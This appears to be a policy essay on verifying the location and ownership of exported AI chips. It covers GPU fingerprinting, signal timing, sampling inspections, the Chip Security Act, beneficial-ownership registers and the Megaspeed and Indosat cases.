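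The method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because a device with a copied key could stay in Johor and answer in place of a chip that has left. Nvidia's current chips hold their keys in a security system called Confidential Computing. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design it to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, and a smuggling network with good engineers would have that access.

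### Recognising a chip by its flaws

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their manufacturing flaws instead of their keys. They tried this using only software on Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100.

An H200 has many processing units that work at the same time. In the test, the units repeatedly race to add 1 to a shared counter. Small differences between chips affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order serves as a fingerprint. The server also sends a random number, called a seed, that changes how long each unit waits before it joins a race. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner can't record one reply and reuse it.

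The two researchers rented 24 H200s through a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They kept eight of every ten runs as references and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched a single run correctly 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). When they took the better match of two runs, they were right every time (98.5 to 100 per cent).

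Those results are promising, but they come from only 24 chips. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, a registrar who tested 100,000 chips once each would misidentify 1,200. Even the perfect score for paired runs is compatible with 1,500 errors in 100,000 tests. The error rate might also be higher in a larger collection, which would contain more chips that resemble each other. But the registrar would usually need to compare a chip only with its own record, which is easier than picking it out from thousands. Tee and Happel say that larger tests are needed, and that they don't yet know whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been moved, restarted or run at a different temperature.

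Combining the fingerprint with a distance check is harder because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varies by 1 per cent, the registrar can't account for 29 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 kilometres away and back. An owner who made the test run 1 per cent faster would gain the same margin. The registrar could use a quick signed reply to check the distance and a separate fingerprint to check the identity, but the two could come from different machines.

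The registry would also need a supply of unused seeds for each chip. Weekly checks for five years would take 260 seeds. If the manufacturer recorded eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, it would have to test every chip for about 100 minutes before selling it. That seems reasonable for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would help against smuggling.

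On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees the next day. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) says the requirement applies to AI cloud companies abroad that rent out Nvidia's chips, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" of them. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other companies' designs.

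CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Register, explains how the software works. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-centre chip. The software collects figures such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's verification server. A registrar could use the network delay to estimate distance, but the summary doesn't explain how Nvidia makes this estimate or how often it is wrong.

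Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia", which seems to conflict with CafeF's description. If the customer holds the data and passes it on only when officials ask, a customer with missing chips has time to prepare an explanation.

TechCrunch also reported that the software can't identify smuggled chips on its own. A buyer in Shanghai has no reason to install it, so officials would notice a smuggled chip only because it wasn't responding, and only if a registry showed that it should be.

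Nvidia was less open about tracking before the announcement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Representative Bill Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster, who cosponsored the Chip Security Act to require location checks, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the remark. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

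Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is second-hand. But Nvidia has since told customers to use software that it says can verify a chip's location, so it would be hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible. Nvidia has not announced anything that shows whether the software would still work if a customer tried to deceive it.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can also visit data centres, and they don't have to look at every chip. Suppose a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, and an inspector picks *n* entries at random from a long list. The chance that all of those chips are in place is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

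1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who makes 298 random checks has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>298</sup>) of finding that at least one is missing. The table shows roughly how many checks the inspector needs in other cases.

| Share missing | 90% chance of finding a gap | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 44 |
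| 1% | 229 | 298 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,301 | 2,994 | 4,603 |

Fist and Grunewald's figure of 229 checks for a million exported chips comes from the same calculation. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the stock, so 298 are enough for 100,000 chips or for ten million. A small stock needs slightly fewer. At a site with 1,000 chips, ten of them missing, 258 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

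If all 298 sampled chips are in place, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the stock is missing. In a stock of a million chips, several thousand could still be missing, enough for a large cluster.

The sample also has to come from the whole list. Suppose a company has 100 equal sites and has secretly emptied one of them. Inspectors who visit three sites at random and check 100 chips at each have only a 3 per cent chance of choosing the empty one. If they draw 298 chips at random from the whole list, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that chips are missing, but they will have to visit about 95 sites. Travel is therefore likely to be most of the cost of random sampling.

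BIS has few people to send. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that a single export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia, and that inspections have historically reached less than 1 per cent of goods. Signal timing could save this officer a lot of travel by showing which chips don't respond. The officer should still check some of the chips that do, because a device using a copied key would respond too.

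### Surprise visits and serial numbers

An inspector should choose which chips to check after she arrives. If she sends the company a list of 298 serial numbers the week before, it can pass by having only those chips in place. She should find each chip in its listed rack, read its serial number both electronically and from the label, and have the chip sign a random number. If a chip is missing, the company should get a short time to explain, since the chip may be at a repair shop.

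Counting chips without checking their serial numbers proves much less. Suppose a company claims 5,000 chips at each of two sites but owns only 5,000 in total. It could show them to an inspector at the first site, move them, and show them again at the second, and both counts would match its claim. Checking serial numbers would reveal this unless the company had also swapped the labels, and checking the keys would make that deception harder too. Without serial numbers, inspectors would have to count the chips at both sites on the same day.

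Advance notice also helps a dishonest company more when the inspector only counts chips. With two weeks' warning, the company can borrow any chips of the right model. If the inspector checks each chip's number and key, the company has to bring back the actual chips, which it may manage if it has only lent them out but may be impossible if it has sold them to someone in Shanghai. For this reason, Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be.

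Some notice of an inspection is hard to avoid, because data centres have their own security rules and a foreign government may have to admit the inspector. As a reasonable compromise, owners could agree in advance to visits at a day's notice, and the inspector could tell them which chips she wants to see only once she is in the building.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the available methods in a 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said they had considered five kinds:

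- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by satellite, network connections or signal timing

They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four conditions. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. A mail-in inspection, for example, shows that the owner can still get hold of the chip, but not where it was running the week before.

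The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise added that signal timing has serious limitations, and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

A result that holds in every scenario is unusually strong, and this one makes sense because sending a signal costs almost nothing compared with a flight to Malaysia. But the scenarios are simulated, and no government has yet used signal timing against smugglers, so there are no field data on how often smugglers would succeed in faking a reply.

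Signal timing would show officials only that a plugged-in chip was somewhere within several hundred kilometres of a server. Newspapers sometimes make the technology sound more powerful than that. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a November 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the proposed system to Apple's Find My, which usually shows people where their phone is on a map.

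### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check for exported advanced chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026.

The committee's text, which Rehman quotes, would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to move much faster than the one-year deadline. Foster's original plan gave it six months, according to Reuters.

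Under the bill, chip makers would also have to share credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, Asianet Newsable reported when the committee passed it.

The bill seems to leave out chips that are already installed abroad, unless someone sells or moves them. It also gives officials no power to switch off a chip that is found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting.

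The bill doesn't require signal timing. Infobae lists three options: site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip. These differ greatly in how well they support a claimed location. A sworn statement only records the location, although lying in one may be a crime. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and inventory tools are among the methods that failed CSET's test. The Commerce Department's regulations could therefore matter more than the bill. CSET recommends that BIS accept only methods that meet all four of its conditions.

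Commentators disagree about who chooses the method. Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose, and the department could require a second method if necessary. If Heritage is right, a company with something to hide would presumably start with the weakest method.

At the start of December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final version. Eastland's unnamed sources said that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed and that the bills had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half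 a century. If it became law that month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Is tracking feasible, safe and worth the trouble?

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued against the original bill on the grounds that tracking wouldn't work at scale, that it would create security risks, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden.

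Supporters point out that the technology exists. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. This shows that a company can track a very large number of its own chips, but an export agency has to deal with owners who may be trying to deceive it.

Hoefer also wrote that someone could easily route location signals through proxies or switch them off. He is right about switching them off, though a chip that stopped responding would attract attention. Proxies are a problem for systems that rely on internet addresses, but in systems that rely on signal timing they only add delay, unless the proxy has the chip's key.

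The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that a large smuggling project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument if extracting a key takes laboratory work on each chip, because the work then grows with the size of the cluster. It would fail if someone found a software flaw that exposed the keys in bulk.

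Hoefer objected on security grounds that beacons or "call home" features would give hackers a new target and could reveal sensitive sites. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one. Signal timing needs no beacon, since it uses a network connection and a key that the chip already has. Its results would still amount to a map of the world's AI data centres, so Hoefer's worry about revealing sensitive sites is reasonable, and the clause on kill switches doesn't address it.

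In reply to concerns about the burden, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill lets companies use on-site audits, so a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet could still comply. The Atlantic Council calls the bill a "low-burden" solution. That is plausible for a cloud company that already monitors its chips, but handling false alarms could be expensive. If officials checked a million chips every day and one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, they would have to explain 1,000 false alarms a day. The registry could cut this number by repeating each failed check before anyone contacts the owner. The Atlantic Council itself says BIS would need more money and staff to follow up suspicious results.

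Hoefer's best point is that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore, he wrote, could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council accepts that a chip's location can't fully show how it is used, and wants officials to look at corporate ownership and cloud access as well. Hoefer would rather vet customers and watch resellers than track chips. But a well-vetted customer can still resell a rack, as someone apparently did with the one Gigabyte traced to Malaysia. A location check could have revealed the problem months before a Shanghai bank's loan filing did.

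## Checking who owns the registered company

To vet a company, a registrar has to identify the people who own it. Anyone can own chips through a company set up last month, and that company can belong to another company in a country that keeps shareholders' names private.

The registrar would start with the national company register, which usually lists a company's date of incorporation, former names, registered address and directors, and in many countries its shareholders. If a shareholder is itself a company, the registrar would look that one up too, and continue until the chain ends in people, a government or a company with listed shares. The registrar often can't trace the chain through places like the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't see who holds a company's shares. It would then have to ask the registrant for certified copies of the share register, and refuse the entry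 without them.

Registered addresses are worth a visit. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* reports that an interior designer was using the address of Swiftdata, the Singapore company that owns Megaspeed, when reporters visited on 11 November 2026. He said that he had been there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata. The same company secretary serves both firms, and secretaries often lend clients an address, so this doesn't prove that Swiftdata is a sham. But a registrar who went there would have found nobody from Swiftdata to interview.

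A director may be a nominee who signs what somebody else tells him to. Company registers rarely distinguish nominees from directors who run the business, so the registrar should ask the director what the company bought, from whom and with what money. In a separate chip-fraud case in Singapore, it took a police investigation to establish that one of the accused, Li, controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life, according to Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026).

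Large purchases also leave financial records. A company with a few million dollars that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips is using somebody else's money, perhaps a bank loan or a customer's advance payment. The registrar should ask for loan agreements and details of large deposits. Many countries also keep a public record of assets that companies have pledged to lenders.

Contracts can give someone control without any shares. A lender may have the right to approve new customers, or an investor may hold an option to buy the whole company for a dollar. Some groups use such contracts openly. The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) notes that Alibaba Group Holding, a Cayman Islands company, has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. But private agreements usually don't appear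 in any register, so the registrar has to rely on registrants to declare them. The law could encourage honesty by making undeclared control agreements unenforceable, so that a hidden controller couldn't go to court if the nominee stopped obeying.

### A chain in which nobody reaches 25 per cent

Suppose a company called Marlin Compute registers 5,000 chips. Marlin Asia owns 60 per cent of Marlin Compute, Marlin Holdings owns 60 per cent of Marlin Asia, and Vera Stahl owns 60 per cent of Marlin Holdings. At each layer, two unrelated investors own 20 per cent each. To find each person's stake in Marlin Compute, the registrar multiplies the percentages down the chain.

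| Layer | Majority shareholder | Its stake in Marlin Compute | Stake of each other investor in Marlin Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlin Compute | Marlin Asia | 60% | 20% |
| Marlin Asia | Marlin Holdings | 60% × 60% = 36% | 20% × 60% = 12% |
| Marlin Holdings | Vera Stahl | 60% × 36% = 21.6% | 20% × 36% = 7.2% |

No individual reaches 25 per cent, so on a form that asks only for multiplied stakes, Marlin Compute could truthfully declare that it has no beneficial owner. But Stahl controls the company, because she appoints the board of Marlin Holdings. Marlin Holdings uses its majority to appoint the board of Marlin Asia, which does the same at Marlin Compute. If she wants the 5,000 chips to go to a particular tenant, the other six investors can't outvote her.

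A registrar would catch this by tracing who holds the majority at each layer, as well as multiplying the percentage stakes. British law, for example, treats someone who holds a majority in a company as holding all of that company's shares in the next one down.

Suppose Stahl sells 15 per cent of Marlin Holdings to a former colleague, who gives her a power of attorney over his votes. Her own holding falls to 45 per cent and her multiplied stake to 16.2 per cent, so on paper she meets neither test, but she still casts 60 per cent of the votes at Marlin Holdings. No share register would show this, but the power of attorney would, and the loan papers might too if the bank had insisted on her signature.

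The form should therefore ask who can appoint and remove most of the directors at each layer of ownership, and whether anyone votes on another person's behalf. It should also list every shareholder with more than about 5 per cent. That adds at most 20 names per layer, which investigators could check for relatives and former colleagues.

### How general registers of owners have performed

Britain opened a public register of "people with significant control" in 2016, mostly meaning those with more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes. For years the registrar, Companies House, published what companies filed without checking it. The campaign group Global Witness analysed the data in 2018 and found that about 335,000 of roughly four million companies declared no such person. Some may have been right, since a company with many small shareholders can have no controller. Other entries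 were plainly wrong. About 4,000 of the owners were listed as under two years old, and more than 10,000 companies named a foreign company where the rules generally called for a person.

Companies House gained powers to query and reject filings in March 2024. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and controllers have had to prove who they are, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. That transition ended only last month, so it's too early to compare error rates fairly. The checks should stop people from registering babies and invented names, but a nominee can still pass them by proving their own identity. In the terms used for registry entries, the person's identity is verified, but the claim that they control the company is still only recorded.

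Gaps in the law can hide more owners than false filings do. Britain's separate register of overseas companies that own property, opened in 2022, requires a regulated professional to verify each entry. But researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick found in 2023 that the public couldn't see essential facts about the beneficial owners of about seven in ten of the properties. Much of this information was lawfully hidden, because trusts held many of the properties and the government did not publish the trusts' details. If a compute registry exempted trusts, owners would probably hold many of their chips through them.

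Professionals don't always do the checks either. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies anonymously, and emailed about 3,700 firms that sell this service. Their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that in 48 per cent of replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all. A compute registrar could test the firms that vouch for its registrants in the same way.

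A 2021 US law required about 32 million companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, for a database closed to the public. By early December 2024, weeks before the deadline for existing companies, FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports, and lawsuits then delayed the rest. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, well over 99 per cent of those it had expected to report. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to file.

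A US compute registry therefore could not copy the names of a Delaware company's owners from FinCEN's database and would have to ask for them itself. American companies need checking as much as foreign ones. Hao Global, an American company, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

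EU law used to require countries to open their registers of company owners to the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement as a disproportionate interference with privacy, and Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries shut off public access. A 2024 directive restored access for people with a "legitimate interest" and gave countries until July 2026 to provide it. The directive presumes that journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime have such an interest. The court had good privacy grounds, but closing a register also shuts out people who would check it unpaid. Global Witness could count the infants in the British register only because the data were open.

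These registers mostly failed when they had to cover very large numbers of companies, and a compute registry would cover far fewer. Perhaps 2,000 companies worldwide hold more than 12 million TPP. If 8 per cent of them left the owner blank, roughly the British rate in 2018, a registrar would have to call about 160 companies. If tracing each of the 2,000 took one analyst a week, 45 analysts could finish in a year. But the errors would more often be deliberate. Many British companies probably filed nonsense out of carelessness, while a company with 5,000 smuggled chips would pay lawyers to make its entry look right.

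### Megaspeed from 2015 to 2026

The Chinese gaming group 7Road set up Megaspeed in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, and sold it in March 2023, five months after the United States began restricting chip exports to China. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* found that the new shareholder was Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, joined 7Road International's board on 6 March, and the company became Megaspeed International the next day. She had done business with 7Road since at least 2019, when it agreed to buy a gaming business from her and one of her companies for one billion yuan.

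Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Bloomberg evidently counts from 2023, since the registered company was already eight years old by then.

Megaspeed changed hands again in November 2023, when Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, became its sole shareholder. Swiftdata's owner and sole director, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong, joined Megaspeed's board as Huang left it. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that, despite her formal departure, Huang remained chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers.

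Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia* reports that Megaspeed had about $6 million in cash at the end of 2023 and had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. During 2024, its assets grew from $33 million to almost $3 billion, and its liabilities grew from $23 million to almost $3 billion. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) adds that its cash-flow statement for 2024 shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities. These figures suggest that Megaspeed acquired most of its assets on credit or with customers' money. Its auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, which a company can receive if it reports its debts accurately, whoever the creditors are.

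One creditor, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding. On 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. The Business Times found the pledge in Malaysian corporate records, where it was still active in November 2026. The Financial Times reported that the pledge secured a loan, but the amount isn't in the records. Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars to Megaspeed this way. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to profit if investors believed the claim.

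Huang meanwhile owned a Hong Kong company, VFO, that traded with Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The Straits Times found 105 entries in trade records with VFO as the seller, 90 of them for sales to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. It also found 13 entries in which that subsidiary sold equipment to VFO. Such deals can be lawful, but Huang may have had a say on both sides. In April 2025 she transferred her VFO shares to another BVI company, Linden Vale. It has the same address as Huang Le Limited, though agents' addresses in the BVI often serve many unconnected companies. Linden Vale's ultimate owner is unknown.

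Inspectors and Nvidia staff formed different impressions of Megaspeed's sites. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation, says that a BIS official visited a Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. US officials worried that it might be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

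BIS checked again on 24 June 2025, with Huang present. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that month, after Commerce Department investigators asked for its sales records.

Nvidia continued to defend Megaspeed in public. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, said in October 2025 that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, he described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud business owned and run from outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The claim about shareholders is consistent with the Singapore records, in which Swiftdata held every share, but it doesn't show who controlled Megaspeed or who paid for its chips. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illicit transfers and that it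 complied with all export controls.

The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore's police investigated possibly inaccurate declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to the declarations, but that she had given inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a "stern warning" and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

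Nvidia, which sold the chips, had been vouching for Megaspeed's ownership. The case is a good argument for having somebody other than the seller check who owns a buyer.

Also on 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. US exports to them now need a licence, which the department will refuse by default. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing doesn't prove a crime. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025.

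Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's chip purchases because it lacked a designation that extends it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The companies missing from the list matter more for a registry. The seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the list omits Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and the Hong Kong company formerly called VFO, which was renamed Pine Vale in August 2025. An official could have found both in a few minutes in a register that linked companies to their parents, former names and past owners.

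In December, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, and include dealings with an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The total is nearly three times the $4.6 billion of known imports, but approval doesn't mean the hardware was delivered. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that the records neither identify the end users of the computing nor show that any hardware reached China. They do show an Alibaba company doing business with Megaspeed, a link the pledge had already put in a public register two years earlier.

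### Which fields would have revealed the link

Suppose Megaspeed had filed a truthful registry entry at the end of 2024.

| Field | Entry | What a registrar would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore, 2015 | Nothing; the company looks well established |
| Shareholder | Swiftdata, Singapore, 100 per cent | Nothing |
| Beneficial owner by shares | Tan Yong Pong, Singaporean | Nothing |
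| Director | Tan Yong Pong | Little, unless the registrar interviewed him |
| Audit opinion | Unqualified | Nothing |
| Former names and owners | 7Road International; owned by 7Road, then by Huang Le Limited | Chinese origin, two sales in eight months |
| Chief executive | Alice Huang | The previous owner is still in charge |
| Lender | Apex, ultimate parent Alibaba | A Chinese group has a claim on the equipment |
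| Source of funds | About $6 million in cash before purchases worth billions | Somebody else is paying |
| Trade with managers' other companies | VFO, owned by Huang | She may be on both sides of a sale |

Megaspeed's answers to the questions on most forms would have raised no suspicion. A registrar could have confirmed its former names and its lender from company records in Singapore and Malaysia, without Megaspeed's help. The registrar would have had to rely on Megaspeed to say honestly who its chief executive was, and the police say that Huang played down her role. Singapore keeps a register of who controls each company, but only officials can read it, so Megaspeed's filing is not public.

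None of these lines proves that Alibaba used the chips, because a lender can take security over machines it never uses. But the lines would have been reason enough to ask Megaspeed for its tenant list in 2024.

### Checking again after a sale

The March 2023 sale changed how US rules would classify the company. As a 7Road subsidiary, 7Road International would have counted as Chinese under the headquarters test that BIS applied from October 2023. Megaspeed, the same legal company under a new name, did not count as Chinese, at least judging by its share register.

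Nvidia gave its approval during the eight months when Huang's BVI company owned Megaspeed. A registrar who traced the ownership then and checked again a year later would have learned of the sale to Swiftdata about four months after it happened. Registrants should instead report any change of shareholder, director, chief executive or company name within about two weeks, and the registrar should treat the ownership record as out of date until someone has traced the ownership again. Suppliers could withhold new chips until then, which would give the company a reason to hurry.

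After a spin-off, the registrar also needs to know whether the former parent still has any control over the company. The buyer should show what it paid and where the money came from, and both sides should declare any loans, shared staff or rights to buy the company back. The registry entry should list former parents for several years, because old partners may keep doing business together. According to Bloomberg, 7Road acquired 16.7 per cent of Shanghai Kezhan, the firm that listed H200 servers at the Shanghai data centre, in February 2024. 7Road held the stake through a subsidiary it had bought from Alice Huang in 2019. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips to that site.

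A new lender should also prompt a fresh check. Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Apex seven months after Swiftdata took over, and no shares changed hands at the time of the pledge.

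## Checking who actually uses the compute

A tenant list from Megaspeed would have named the companies that paid to use its chips, but it might not have named the actual operator, because a tenant can rent computing for someone else without telling the provider.

### Who can see each link

Each company in a chain deals with its immediate neighbours and often knows little about anyone else.

| Party | What it can see | What it often can't see |
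|---|---|---|
| Investor in the chips | The fund's accounts | Tenants |
| Title owner | The lease and the rent | Which jobs the chips run |
| Colocation operator | Who rents the space, electricity use, visitors | Accounts and jobs |
| Cloud seller | The account, payments and chip-hours | The tenant's customers |
| Tenant | Its own staff, jobs and customers | Whom its customers work for |

A colocation operator can tell from its electricity meter that the machines in its building are busy. But it has no account on them, and their network traffic is usually encrypted. If the machines' owner replaces a tenant in Penang with one in Shenzhen, the operator may see the same racks, meter readings and visiting technicians as before.

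A cloud seller knows more, because it opens the account, takes payment and assigns the chips. But its customer may be a reseller, or a consultancy that trains models for clients. The seller can ask who those clients are, but the customer has a commercial reason not to answer, because the seller could then offer them compute directly. A contract can require the customer to check its own clients and to make any reseller among them do the same. The seller can then hold the customer responsible for a false answer, but it still relies on checks it didn't make.

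The people who pay for the chips can be even further removed from the users. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into the fund. In an earlier case that NDTV relayed from the Wall Street Journal, a former bitcoin miner named Derek Aw persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 servers in Brisbane. Three weeks after the servers were installed, a company in Beijing was using them.

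### Indosat and INF Tech

In mid-2024 the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison agreed to buy 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,304 Blackwell chips, from the Californian server maker Aivres for about $100 million. Aivres had also brought in a customer to rent the chips, a Shanghai startup called INF Tech, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Indosat went ahead with the purchase only once it had INF as a customer.

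Accounts of the investigation disagree about where the racks went. The Wall Street Journal's summary of its article, reprinted in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia, and Tom's Hardware places them at Indosat's site in Jakarta as of October 2025. In the original reporting, INF was to use them over a network. According to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that INF never gets physical access to them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* instead says they were delivered to "Chinese shores". PC Gamer was summarising the same investigation, so it probably mistook remote access for smuggling.

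It is less clear who runs the building. Indosat said when it announced its Nvidia cloud service in 2024 that the equipment would go into data centres operated by BDx Indonesia, a joint venture in which Indosat is a partner, according to The Jakarta Post's *Pioneer in Indonesia, Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024). None of the accounts confirms that INF's racks are in one of those data centres. If they are, BDx would control the power and physical access, and would need to know only that the machines were Indosat's.

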